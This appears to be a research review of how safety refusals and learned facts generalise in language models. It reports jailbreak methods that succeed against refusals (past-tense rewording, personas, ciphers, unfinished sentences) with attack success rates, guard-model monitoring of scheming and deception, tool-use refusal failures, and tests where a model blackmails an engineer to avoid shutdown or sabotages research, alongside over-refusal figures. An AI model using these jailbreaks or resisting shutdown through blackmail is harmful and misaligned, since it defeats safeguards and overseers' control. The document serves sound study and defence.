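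According to *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot rephrased factual text up to twice when it trained its Kimi K2 model, so that the same facts would appear in different styles. But adding paraphrases usually adds training text, so these results don't show how much of the improvement comes from variety itself.

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, separated the effect of variety from that of repetition. They trained very small models on artificial sequences in which 100 facts, each a pair of symbols, appeared inside ten kinds of background pattern. Each fact appeared about equally often in every condition, but the number of patterns it appeared in ranged from one to nine. They then tested the models on each fact in a pattern where it had not appeared during training.

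Variety slowed learning at first. After about 3,000 training steps, the models with a medium amount of variety recalled facts best in new patterns. By 16,000 steps, the models with the most variety had overtaken them. Models trained on each fact in only one or two patterns were nearly perfect on those patterns, but in two of the three set-ups they failed on new ones, and longer training didn't fix this. In the third set-up, low variety did little harm because the facts always appeared at the same positions in the sequence, which gave the models a cue that carried over to the new patterns.

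The face-name experiments with retrieval practice showed a similar pattern. The result is good evidence that variety itself matters, although the models were tiny and the "facts" were meaningless.

### Stating a fact and using it

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested varied training on the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 language model. They invented facts that mostly contradict what the models had already learned, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. Repeated-statement training used two fixed formats, while varied training used 24 examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and short scenarios.

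O'Neill and colleagues then graded the answers to new questions in two ways. If the question is whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, strict grading requires the right conclusion, that it would melt. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that only states when Zorvathine melts. The difference between the two scores shows how often a model can state a fact but not use it.

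Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict scores after repeated-statement training, but only 3 to 4 points higher after varied training. This held for both model sizes and, in the smaller model, whether training adjusted all the weights or only a small set of added weights.

Extending the repeated training from 24 steps to 192 did not close the gap. The models still did well at stating the fact, but they did not consistently improve at applying it, combining it with other knowledge or contrasting it with the usual rule. The 24 prompts limited to recall and paraphrase reduced the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, so the varied examples did not work only by giving away conclusions. Simple rewording therefore produced most of the benefit here, unlike in some of the human experiments.

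### Why earlier facts survived

O'Neill and colleagues trained models on twenty facts in sequence, starting each round from the weights the previous round had produced, and then tested them on the first nineteen facts. Under strict grading, a model that had learned each fact as a repeated statement answered 1% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% for a model that had learned each fact with varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

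The obvious explanation from encoding variability is that varied teaching gave each fact more cues to protect it. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by varying how they taught an earlier fact separately from how they taught the ten facts that followed. The table shows strict accuracy on the earlier fact at the end.

| How the model learned the earlier fact | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught with varied examples |
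|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching the later facts with varied examples raised retention of the earlier fact by an average of 37.6 points (the difference between the columns). Encoding variability predicts that teaching the earlier fact itself with varied examples would improve its retention (the difference between the rows), but this changed retention by −2.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So variety made a new fact more usable straight away, but it did not protect that fact from later training.

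Training on repeated statements seems to make a model mix later facts into its answers about earlier ones. When the model could no longer use a fact taught by repetition at all, 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. In the median case, the earlier fact's original statement still kept about 69% of the increase in log-probability (the logarithm of how likely the model rates a piece of text) that training had given it. This looks like a person failing to recall something that is still in memory. But O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the lost answers, and a model may rate a sentence as likely without storing a usable fact.

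Another possible explanation for the result of their preferred comparison is that varied training preserved earlier facts simply because it changed the model less. Twenty-four steps on one sentence change the weights more than twenty-four steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. Varied training still lowered the model's average score on a small set of general tests from 81% to 62% over the twenty facts.

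### Supplied answers and the model's own

The 1% and 46% figures come from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a "student" copy of a model learns to match the predictions of a "teacher" copy. Only the teacher had the new fact in its prompt. In the off-policy version, the student trained on answers the teacher had written beforehand. In the on-policy version, the student wrote its own answers as it learned, and the teacher's predictions served as corrections.

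All the distillation runs used the same 24 varied prompts for each fact. After training on twenty facts, the off-policy version had 13% accuracy on the earlier ones. Two on-policy versions, which used different measures of the mismatch between student and teacher, had 27% and 31%. On-policy distillation resembles retrieval practice with feedback, so its advantage over the off-policy version fits the human evidence. But both on-policy versions did worse than supervised fine-tuning on varied answers (46%), which is closer to restudy.

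A difference in model strength confounds this comparison of practice and restudy. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the supplied answers, whereas the distillation runs depended on what a small, much weaker Qwen3 model could say with the fact in its context. The result also may not apply to refusals, which most models can already write without learning a new fact.

### Facts that stay in one language

Translation is a severe test of how far a fact depends on its wording, because it changes almost every word of a question but keeps the meaning. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) wrote questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. They asked each question in the language of its article and then in the other 11. When the leading commercial models of early 2025 answered correctly in the original language, they also answered correctly in another language 61%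 to 67% of the time. Models transferred facts more easily between languages with the same script.

Hints helped the model recall facts, much as cues help people. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 62% to 70% when the prompt named the language of the original article, and to 76% when it gave the article's title. The model had stored some of the facts it missed but could not produce them from the translated question alone.

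Goldman and colleagues could only infer from Wikipedia which languages a fact had appeared in, so some apparent transfer may have been direct learning. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, ruled this out by controlling the training data. They continued training a small English model on Persian text, after deleting every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. Of the facts that the model got right in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian, choosing from five possible answers. A model with no Persian training scored 27.5% on the same measure, so little knowledge had transferred.

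*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic cause of this than differences in grammar and culture. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learn a separate internal representation for each. Gaber and colleagues inserted invented facts, in many paraphrases, into the training text of models learning English and Arabic. Seeing a fact in one language helped a model answer questions in the other only 0.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. In a larger model, the figure was 5.9%.

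They then replaced Arabic with a second copy of English that was identical except for its separate set of tokens. Nothing learned in one copy transferred to the other, even with paraphrases, as the sampling model predicts when study and test share no elements.

Gaber and colleagues also set the overlap directly by making matching tokens share part of their internal representation. When the tokens shared 20%, a fact seen in one copy was worth 8.6% of a fact seen in the other. When they shared 50%, it was worth 82.7%. Transfer therefore depends on overlap, but not in the simple proportion that Atkinson and Estes assumed. Meaning also affected transfer. Replacing each Arabic word with its English translation raised the value from 0.9% to 12.6%, while replacing it with an unrelated English word raised it only to 3.0%.

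Language can affect a model's skills as well as its use of facts. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had small models play games against themselves in different languages. Nim, a game of taking objects from piles, has a known winning strategy. Two of the three models mentioned and used that strategy much less often in Arabic and Hebrew, even though the rules and positions were the same.

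### How a fact differs from a refusal

To learn where an invented person works, a model has to link that person's name to one employer out of hundreds, and training on other people can't teach it which one. Refusal, by contrast, is the same response to many different requests, so training on some of them can strengthen it for the rest.

Refusals may therefore transfer between languages more readily than facts do. Researchers can often make a model refuse more or less by adding or removing one pattern in its internal activity, known as the refusal direction. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that a direction taken from one language also works in others, provided the model's safety training is effective in those languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that directions from languages with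 very weak safety behaviour did not work reliably in any language. Even when languages share a direction, the model may have learned to refuse in each one separately, so these results don't show that refusals taught only in English would carry over to other languages.

Varying every example is also less important when the examples share a response. In the biography experiment, varying some people's biographies made other people's facts usable, even though each fact was different. Harmful requests all call for the same response, so rewording some of them could help the model refuse others that appear in only one wording. But the experiment on later facts suggests that narrow training after safety training might weaken refusals, however varied the safety training was.

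Training a model to give the same response to many prompts also risks over-refusal. The fact experiments have no exact counterpart to this, because a model cannot improve its score on 100,000 people by naming the same employer every time. The closest equivalent is when recently learned facts intrude into answers about earlier ones.

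## Do refusals carry over to phrasings and jailbreak types left out of training?

Refusals usually carry over to new harmful requests phrased in ways that training covered, but much less reliably to phrasings and jailbreak types left out of training. Training on more jailbreak types tends to help. However, most experiments that show this also changed something else, such as the number or difficulty of the examples, so the benefit of variety alone is hard to measure.

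### A change of tense

The best-known case of refusals failing to carry over involves only a change of tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a language model turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. They made 20 attempts at each request on each of eight chat models and counted the attack as successful if any attempt got a harmful answer. On GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, the success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for past-tense ones. It rose from 0% to 53% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Meta's Llama 3 8B. These figures used GPT-4 to judge which answers were harmful. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the past-tense figure for GPT-4o was 65%.

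Repeated attempts explain only part of the increase, since a single past-tense version succeeded against GPT-4o 57% of the time. Some requests were also much more resistant than others. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 20 attempts would have worked on practically every request, but they failed on 12 of the 100. On most models the attack nearly always worked for hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that requests in the second group contain more conspicuous words, which are often enough to produce a refusal. Those words would be cues in the theory's sense, because they remain after the tense changes.

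Protection against one attack also failed to extend to the past-tense attack. R2D2, a model with extra training against automated attacks, gave harmful answers to 98% of the requests in the past tense. Those automated attacks use a computer search to find a string of characters that weakens refusals when added to a request. Such strings worked on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 47% of the time but on GPT-4o only 1%. The past-tense attack, scored by the same judge, worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 47% of the time and on GPT-4o 65%. OpenAI had apparently made GPT-4o resistant to a known attack, but that resistance didn't cover the past-tense attack, which was then unknown.

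The failure is surprising because refusals seem to carry over better to translated prompts, which are changed much more. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite two earlier studies in which safety training in English carried over to other languages. If refusals depended on the words a new prompt shares with the training examples, they should carry over more easily to a change of tense, which replaces far fewer words than translation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but has to represent past and present differently. They did not measure this, but it would fit the finding of Gaber and colleagues that facts transfer between two sets of tokens when the model's internal representations of them overlap.

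Changing the tense may also change what a request appears to mean, because people often ask about the past out of historical interest. Rewriting requests to be about the future was less effective, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Safety training may include more requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, which would be a gap in coverage of the kind that encoding variability describes. Or models may treat historical questions as more innocent, in which case the cues for refusal are still present but the past tense adds a competing cue for answering. Unlike the single-element rule, the proportion rule allows for such competition.

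### Training on the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense. They paired 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests with one fixed refusal sentence and kept the other 50 requests for testing. Every training run used the same 394 refusals, but the number of ordinary conversations mixed in ranged from about 900 to 19,300. To measure over-refusal, they used 100 borderline but harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

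| Refusals as a share of the training set | Attack success rate in the past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

This is a new-request test, because the training and test prompts asked for different things in the same kind of phrasing. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to refuse past-tense requests it had never seen, so its refusals generalised to new requests within a phrasing that the training covered. The study did not test the retrained models on untrained phrasings, such as the future tense, and it had no varied training set to compare with the past-tense one.

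Over-refusal depended heavily on how many ordinary conversations the training set contained. With the same 394 refusals, it was 6% when refusals made up a fiftieth of the set and 61% when they made up almost a third. The mixture with the smallest share of refusals was a reasonable compromise. Llama 3 8B, without extra training, had a similar attack success rate (27%) but refused 19% of the harmless requests. However, the harmless requests matched the harmful ones by topic, and the study reports no test on harmless questions about the past. If training had linked the past tense itself to refusal, the model would be more likely to refuse a history student's questions.

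### The past tense in later models

OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, were not much more resistant. The attack success rate was 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much. A separate filter on incoming prompts had the same weakness, blocking 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

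*TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used a much stricter measure, which counted success per attempt and only for answers with the highest harm score. Past-tense versions of its requests succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 5% on GPT-4o mini, compared with 1% and 0% for the originals. These rates are lower than the earlier ones, but an attacker can try again, and a 5% chance per attempt becomes a 64% chance over 20 independent attempts.

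*PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports success rates of 67%, 83% and 100% for past-tense rewording on three image generators, including recent ones from OpenAI and Google, when the attack adapted to each refusal. The weakness therefore persists in models released after 2024. But image generators have different safeguards from chat models, and an adaptive attack is harder to resist than a fixed prompt, so these figures don't show how often a chat model released in 2026 would answer a harmful question reworded in the past tense.

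### Varying the words, topics and tactics

Wu and colleagues also tested variety in training, using a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they describe as unaligned. They had a language model write thousands of harmful requests in the voices of different invented characters, and GPT-4o mini write a safe and considerate reply to each. They varied the words, topics and jailbreak tactics in separate experiments.

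An experiment on wording compared three training sets of 3,000 examples each. One sampled the full range of requests, another kept the requests' harmful intent but simplified their vocabulary, and the third contained only requests that closely resembled one another. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the attack success rate was 27% without training, 19% after training on either of the less varied sets, and 12% after training on the full range. The benchmarks mostly test new requests. Because the number of examples was fixed, the result is good evidence that varied wording helps. The comparison with the simplified set is the stronger evidence, since the set of similar requests may also have covered fewer topics. However, a test of encoding variability would put the same request into several wordings, whereas this experiment varied the vocabulary from one request to the next.

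As encoding specificity predicts, a model trained on two of 14 categories of harm did somewhat better on those two than a model trained on all 14, and worse on the others.

The experiment on tactics bears most directly on new jailbreak types. Wu and colleagues built three training sets from the same underlying requests. The first phrased them only in the past tense. The second used only ReNeLLM, a method that disguises a request by paraphrasing it, changing its structure and misspelling words. The mixed set used six methods: the past tense, ReNeLLM, ciphers, computer code, less common languages and invented personas. The table gives the attack success rate for the model trained on each set, on five of the seven benchmarks.

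| Training | Past-tense prompts | Persona prompts | Chinese prompts | DAN collection | JailbreakV collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 44% | 35% | 49% | 45% |
| Past tense only | 12% | 49% | 23% | 30% | 28% |
| ReNeLLM only | 20% | 36% | 8% | 26% | 24% |
| Six methods mixed | 3% | 9% | 8% | 20% | 19% |

The mixed set did best or tied for best on every benchmark, and it had no advantage in number of examples because all the sets used the same requests. But its largest advantages were on past-tense and persona prompts, both of which were included in its training examples. Those two results, like the retraining of GPT-3.5 Turbo, show the benefit of including a jailbreak type in training.

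The new-framing tests in this table are those where a model trained on one method faced another, and their results are uneven. Training on ReNeLLM alone cut the success rate of past-tense prompts from 41% to 20% and that of persona prompts from 44% to 36%. Persona prompts succeeded slightly more often, 49% of the time, after training on past-tense prompts alone. Wu and colleagues attribute the transfer to similarities between tactics, but they did not measure those similarities independently of the results. Their explanation is plausible for ReNeLLM, whose paraphrases may resemble a change of tense.

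Other researchers assembled the jailbreaks in DAN and JailbreakV, so these collections are probably the best guide to how the models would handle attacks in general. Training on the mixed set improved on training on ReNeLLM alone by 6 percentage points on DAN and 5 on JailbreakV. However, some of the collected jailbreaks may use tactics from the mixed set.

More surprisingly, training on the mixed set also worked better than past-tense training against past-tense prompts, even though only some of the mixed examples used the past tense. This goes against the sampling model, as did Salan and colleagues' similar result for familiar questions. But here the model may have learned more from the mixed examples simply because they were harder. Wu and colleagues included a disguised request in the mixed set only if it had already got past Llama 3.1 8B, and they describe no such filter for the other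 two sets.

How much a varied training set helps also depends on the model. Training on WildBreak, a dataset that combines tactics from earlier collections, reduced the success rate of persona prompts from 44% to 14% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 75% to 71% on Google's Gemma 7B.

### When one type is enough and when three are not

In some cases a model doesn't need varied training prompts. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that strengthens or weakens a small number of selected attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The average rejection rate for attacks was 96.58% after training on three families of harmful prompts (plain requests, jailbreak templates written by people, and requests with automatically generated strings) and 96.44% after training on plain requests alone. Training only on human-written templates gave 98.32%, and training only on requests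 with automated strings gave 97.18%, both slightly better than the mixture. Over-refusal stayed between 10% and 12% throughout.

Every jailbreak was a new framing for the model trained only on plain requests, yet fewer than 4% of attacks got through. This may be because the underlying model could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones and only needed to link that distinction more strongly to refusal. The low rate also left very little room for varied training to do better. The comparison changed only the harmful examples, but the families may have contributed different numbers of them.

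Training on several types can also fail when the untrained types look very similar to the trained ones. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, studied attacks that leave a harmful request as an unfinished sentence. Models tend to finish the sentence with harmful content and refuse only afterwards. The attack ends with a short connecting phrase that prompts the model to continue. Kim and colleagues sorted these phrases into nine kinds by function, such as introducing a method, giving an example or numbering a step.

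They then trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to refuse immediately, using 1,000 unfinished requests with three endings: a phrase that introduces a method, a phrase that introduces an example, and a bare comma. Afterwards the model resisted the method phrase much better, but its resistance to the other two endings hardly changed. Among the kinds of phrase left out of training, those that number a step became less effective as attacks, but most of the others became more effective.

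This is a new-framing test, although it looks more like a rewording test to a human reader because the endings differ by only a few words. Kim and colleagues argue that the model learned a shortcut. The method phrase is distinctive, which makes it a good signal for refusal, while a phrase that introduces an example is a weak signal because it appears constantly in harmless text. In stimulus sampling theory, the common phrase would already be strongly linked to another response, continuing to write, and a thousand examples did not replace those links.

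The experiment shows that three types of a closely related attack were not enough for the model to learn what they had in common. Variety may still have helped, because the experiment had no comparison with 1,000 examples of a single ending. When Kim and colleagues applied the same training to the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, attacks on it succeeded more often. They think this was because Qwen3 tends to reinterpret a harmful request in a safe way, and the training made it refuse bluntly instead.

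The weakness may also matter less in ordinary use than these results suggest. When the researchers gave Llama the prompts as raw text, unfinished requests succeeded 58% of the time and finished ones 33%. In the chat format that Llama normally uses, the figures were 18% and 17%. But the gap persisted for Qwen3 in its chat format, at 66% and 42%. These rates count any answer with a harm score above zero, including mildly harmful ones.

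### Guard models and unfamiliar failures

In all these experiments on chat models, it is hard to establish that a jailbreak is really new to the model. Developers don't publish everything in their safety training, so the model's earlier training may have covered a type that the researcher held out. The model could then seem to generalise to that type when it had already been trained on it.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, dealt with this by training their own guard models. A guard model is a separate classifier that reads a conversation and labels it safe or unsafe. It doesn't write replies, so it can't refuse requests, but a developer can use its labels to block harmful answers. The researchers started with models that had no safety training and trained them on about 85,000 labelled conversations.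 They left out seven kinds of failure: jailbreaks, two forms of deception about software tools, insecure code, extreme flattery, attempts to control the user, and scheming, in which a model's written reasoning reveals a hidden harmful plan.

Each guard was set to flag no more than 1% of ordinary safe conversations. At that setting, a guard built on Google's Gemma 2 9B caught 91% of unsafe conversations similar to its training data, but only 46% of jailbreaks, at most 3% of conversations with tool deception, and none of the insecure code.

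To test whether more varied training would help, Feng and colleagues made two comparisons for each kind of failure. In the first, they trained six guards, adding a different one of the other kinds of failure to each guard's training set, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. They call this the union. In the second, they trained a single guard on all six of the other kinds together. If the single guard did better than the union, it must have learned something from the combination that none of the six guards learned from one added kind. The table gives the results for jailbreaks.

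| Guard built on | Jailbreaks caught without added failures | Caught by the union of six guards | Caught by one guard trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.4% | 46.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 49.5% | 69.5% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.4% | 24.4% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.5% | 46.8% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.0% | 56.4% | 63.3% |

The single guard caught more jailbreaks than the union in only one of the six models. It did better on scheming in all six, catching 82% with Gemma 2 9B, for example, compared with the union's 58%. It did worse on attempts to control the user in all six. Feng and colleagues conclude that diverse training data helps with some new failures but that developers should not rely on it.

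That conclusion may be slightly too harsh. Each guard in the union could wrongly flag 1% of safe conversations, so the six together could flag up to 6%, while the single guard had to stay at 1%. A looser limit also makes it easier to catch unsafe conversations. Compared with guards that had no added failures, the single guard caught more jailbreaks in five of the six models and almost exactly as many in the sixth. But the single guard also had almost 9,700 more conversations, so that comparison did not hold the number of examples fixed.

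Neither comparison shows what happens when a developer adds more types of jailbreak, because when jailbreaks were the test, the added conversations were about topics such as flattery and insecure code. Both the harmful behaviour and its surface form were new, so this test was more severe than the new-framing test. Under the sampling model, q would be high and variety should help little, so an improvement of more than 10 points in five of the six models is fairly encouraging.

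Feng and colleagues had more consistent success by detecting unfamiliarity directly. They measured how far a conversation's representation inside the guard lay from those of the training data, and how improbable its text was, then added both measures to the guard's own score. With Gemma 2 9B, this raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 46% to 70%. But the combined system also raised many false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of harmless conversation. It flagged 98% of safe conversations in Swahili, although none of them resembled an attack. When the researchers used only the measure based on internal representations, adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to its reference data cut the false alarms from 98% to 8%. To add such examples, however, a developer would first have to know which kind of conversation was missing.

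### Variety or number of examples?

None of these studies ran the most direct test of encoding variability, which would compare training on the same requests repeated in one jailbreak type with training on those requests spread over several types. Two other studies of chat models still help to separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of jailbreak examples and tried to make them as different from one another as possible. They collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts of 32 families from two years of research papers and recorded the internal activity each prompt produced in Mistral 7B, a chat model with weak safety training. Many prompts that looked different produced similar activity, so a set that seems varied to a person may contain a lot of repetition for the model.

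To avoid this repetition, they chose training prompts one at a time, each time taking the one whose internal activity was furthest from that of the prompts already chosen. They compared training on these with training on the same number of random prompts from the pool, adding the same harmless examples to both sets. The table shows how many of 2,000 harmful prompts each model explicitly refused. One benchmark, WildJailbreak, contains a broad range of jailbreaks, and the other combines several jailbreak techniques in each prompt.

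| Jailbreak examples in training | WildJailbreak, random | WildJailbreak, selected | Combined techniques, random | Combined techniques, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125 | 141 | 169 | 174 |
| 60 | 376 | 388 | 363 | 382 |
| 80 | 402 | 437 | 660 | 690 |
| 100 | 461 | 498 | 905 | 940 |

Selected examples led to more refusals on both benchmarks at every set size tested, including 70 and 90. This is useful evidence for the theory because similarity was estimated from the model's internals before training began. However, the larger selected sets contain the smaller ones, so the results at different sizes are not independent.

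The effect was also very small, with selection adding 5 to 37 refusals per 2,000 prompts, or less than 2 percentage points. Going from 50 to 100 random examples added 336 refusals on WildJailbreak and 736 on the combined techniques. On the combined techniques, careful selection added about as many refusals as one to three extra examples would. But random prompts from 32 families are already varied, so the experiment compared a varied training set with a slightly more varied one. A set of 100 prompts from a single family might have done much worse. The test also mixed all three kinds, since Kang and colleagues did not keep particular jailbreak families out of training.

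More examples eventually stop helping, at least with some forms of training. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained chat models to summarise the answer they would give and check the summary against a safety policy before answering or refusing. The dataset has about 80,000 examples, but a model trained on a random 500 performed about as well as one trained on them all. A random 500 would include about 140 harmful requests in disguise, spread over several jailbreak methods, so discarding more than 99% of the examples still kept much of the variety.

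The same study tested the effect of adding new jailbreak types to training. Most of its disguised requests came from an existing collection, and Cao and colleagues added examples from three other jailbreak methods. The additions improved resistance to two attacks left out of training, which makes this a new-framing test. They also increased the dataset from about 63,000 examples to 80,000, so the larger number of examples could explain some of the improvement. But if 500 examples can do nearly as well as 80,000, another 17,000 would probably have made little difference unless they contained something new.

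## Does it help to vary the situation around a harmful request?

Varying the situation around a harmful request probably makes safety training generalise a little better, but the content of the answers the model learns seems to matter more. The situation includes the system prompt (standing instructions that a company places before a conversation), the tools the model can use, the role it plays and the kind of task it is doing. These can all change while the request stays the same, much as Smith and Handy changed the video clips behind a face. They are therefore the closest match in safety training to the incidental background of a memory experiment.

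### From refusing in chat to refusing with tools

Most safety training has taken place in chat, where a harmful answer is text. But companies increasingly use models as agents, which can also act by calling tools, such as a program that transfers money. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still refuse harmful requests when they have tools. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three versions: one for chat, one for a model with tools, and one that combined tools with jailbreak-style pressure. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as requests for protected data or calls that left out a required authorisation.

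Five open models refused between 44% and 76% of the requests in chat. With tools available, they made unsafe calls for 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. Adding pressure raised that share by at most 14 points, and for three models it had no effect or slightly lowered it. A low share did not always mean that a model was careful, since Command R 7B had the lowest but called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

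Adding safety reminders to the system prompt also reduced the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls, from 25% to 3% in Google's Gemma 3 27B and from 63% to 39% in Qwen3 14B. The reminders worked like cues for refusal, but unlike a background scene, they also contained instructions. The versions with tools were also worded differently from the chat versions, so the tools may not account for the whole gap.

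*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found the same weakness in models that handle images as well as text. It attributes the weakness partly to dilution, because the harmful request becomes a smaller part of the model's input as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request and the image just before the final answer restored some refusals. This fits Atkinson and Estes's proportion rule, in which unfamiliar material weakens a response.

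Refusals learned in chat can still carry over to tools. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models a harmful request, a web address and a tool for fetching the page. They then fine-tuned seven open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none of which involved tools. In three models, calls to the tool for new harmful requests fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, from 70%, 85% and 90%. These models still used the tool for about 95% or more of the harmless requests.

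The other four gave no clean result. One also used the tool less for harmless requests, two stopped using it for them, and one produced garbled tool calls. Nawal and colleagues also trained each model only once. Their experiment shows that refusals can spread to a new kind of task even when the situations in training don't vary, but relying on this would be unwise.

Later training can also undo refusals. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning models for agentic tasks made them refuse harmful tasks less often. O'Neill and colleagues' experiments with facts had suggested the same danger.

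### Unused tools and varied system prompts

Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models. Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* describes the tests that revealed it, which place a model in a fictional scenario where it can achieve its goal only by doing harm. In one, the model manages a company's email and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The test measures whether the model blackmails the engineer.

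*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failures mainly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training, nearly all of which had been chat without tools. It argues that in an unfamiliar situation the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name Claude seems to have cued the behaviour that safety training had taught.

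To test whether more varied situations would help, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. They started from the base model underlying Claude Sonnet 4, after some supervised fine-tuning. The original training prompts covered many harmful topics, but most had no system prompt or only a short one. For the varied version, the researchers left the user's message unchanged and added tool descriptions and longer, more diverse system prompts. The tools weren't useful for any of the requests, and the model was always talking to a human user.

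Mixing in the varied prompts made the model improve faster on three tests of misconduct: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues call the gain "small but significant" in their results, although they write in their introduction that this training substantially reduced misconduct. They compared variants of the same prompts at the same points in training, so extra training does not explain the difference.

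This is the nearest thing to a direct test of encoding variability in safety training, because the request stayed the same while its surroundings changed. But several things besides variety could have produced the gain:

- The misconduct tests involve tools. Adding tool descriptions to training made it more similar to the tests, so encoding specificity alone could explain an improvement. To rule this out, the researchers would need a comparison in which every training prompt had the same tools.
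- Some of the new system prompts argued that it was acceptable to help with the harmful request. They were closer to jailbreaks than to a neutral background, and the model had to learn to resist them.
- The tools and the system prompts changed together, so their separate effects are unknown.

Another result in the same study supports the second explanation. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on good answers, and misconduct fell further when those answers followed a system prompt telling the model to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals. That prompt made bad behaviour more tempting. Smith and Handy similarly argued that changing scenes helped because it made practice harder.

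The outcome measure also limits what the experiment can show about jailbreaks. The misconduct tests give the model an opportunity to do something harmful that nobody has asked for, and it has to recognize the opportunity and not take it. A model could get better at this without getting better at refusing a disguised request for a forged prescription. The study also reports no over-refusal rate for this experiment, so the faster improvement might have come with more refusals of harmless requests.

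### The content of the answers

Changing the answers had a much larger effect than changing the situation. Kutasov and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the misconduct tests, keeping only those in which the model behaved well. They then generated new answers to the same kind of scenario using a system prompt that told the model to be honest, respect rules and leave final decisions to people, and they removed that prompt before training. The new answers were more likely to discuss why the harmful action would be wrong.

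The table shows the average rate of misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4 after each kind of training.

| Training examples | Amount of training text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, ordinary good answers | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, answers that reason about values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
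| Advice conversations | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma. One user responsible for protecting a power grid from hackers asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The model declines to choose a threshold, explains why the grid's engineers and managers should make that decision, and suggests ways of speeding up approval. Nothing in this conversation threatens the model or gives it a chance to blackmail anyone.

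The advice conversations were as effective as a dataset 28 times larger, made up of scenarios that looked like the tests. If only surface cues mattered, those scenarios should have been far more effective. The advice and the tests share an underlying issue, whether to break rules or avoid oversight in pursuit of a reasonable goal, and the model may have learned to respond to that.

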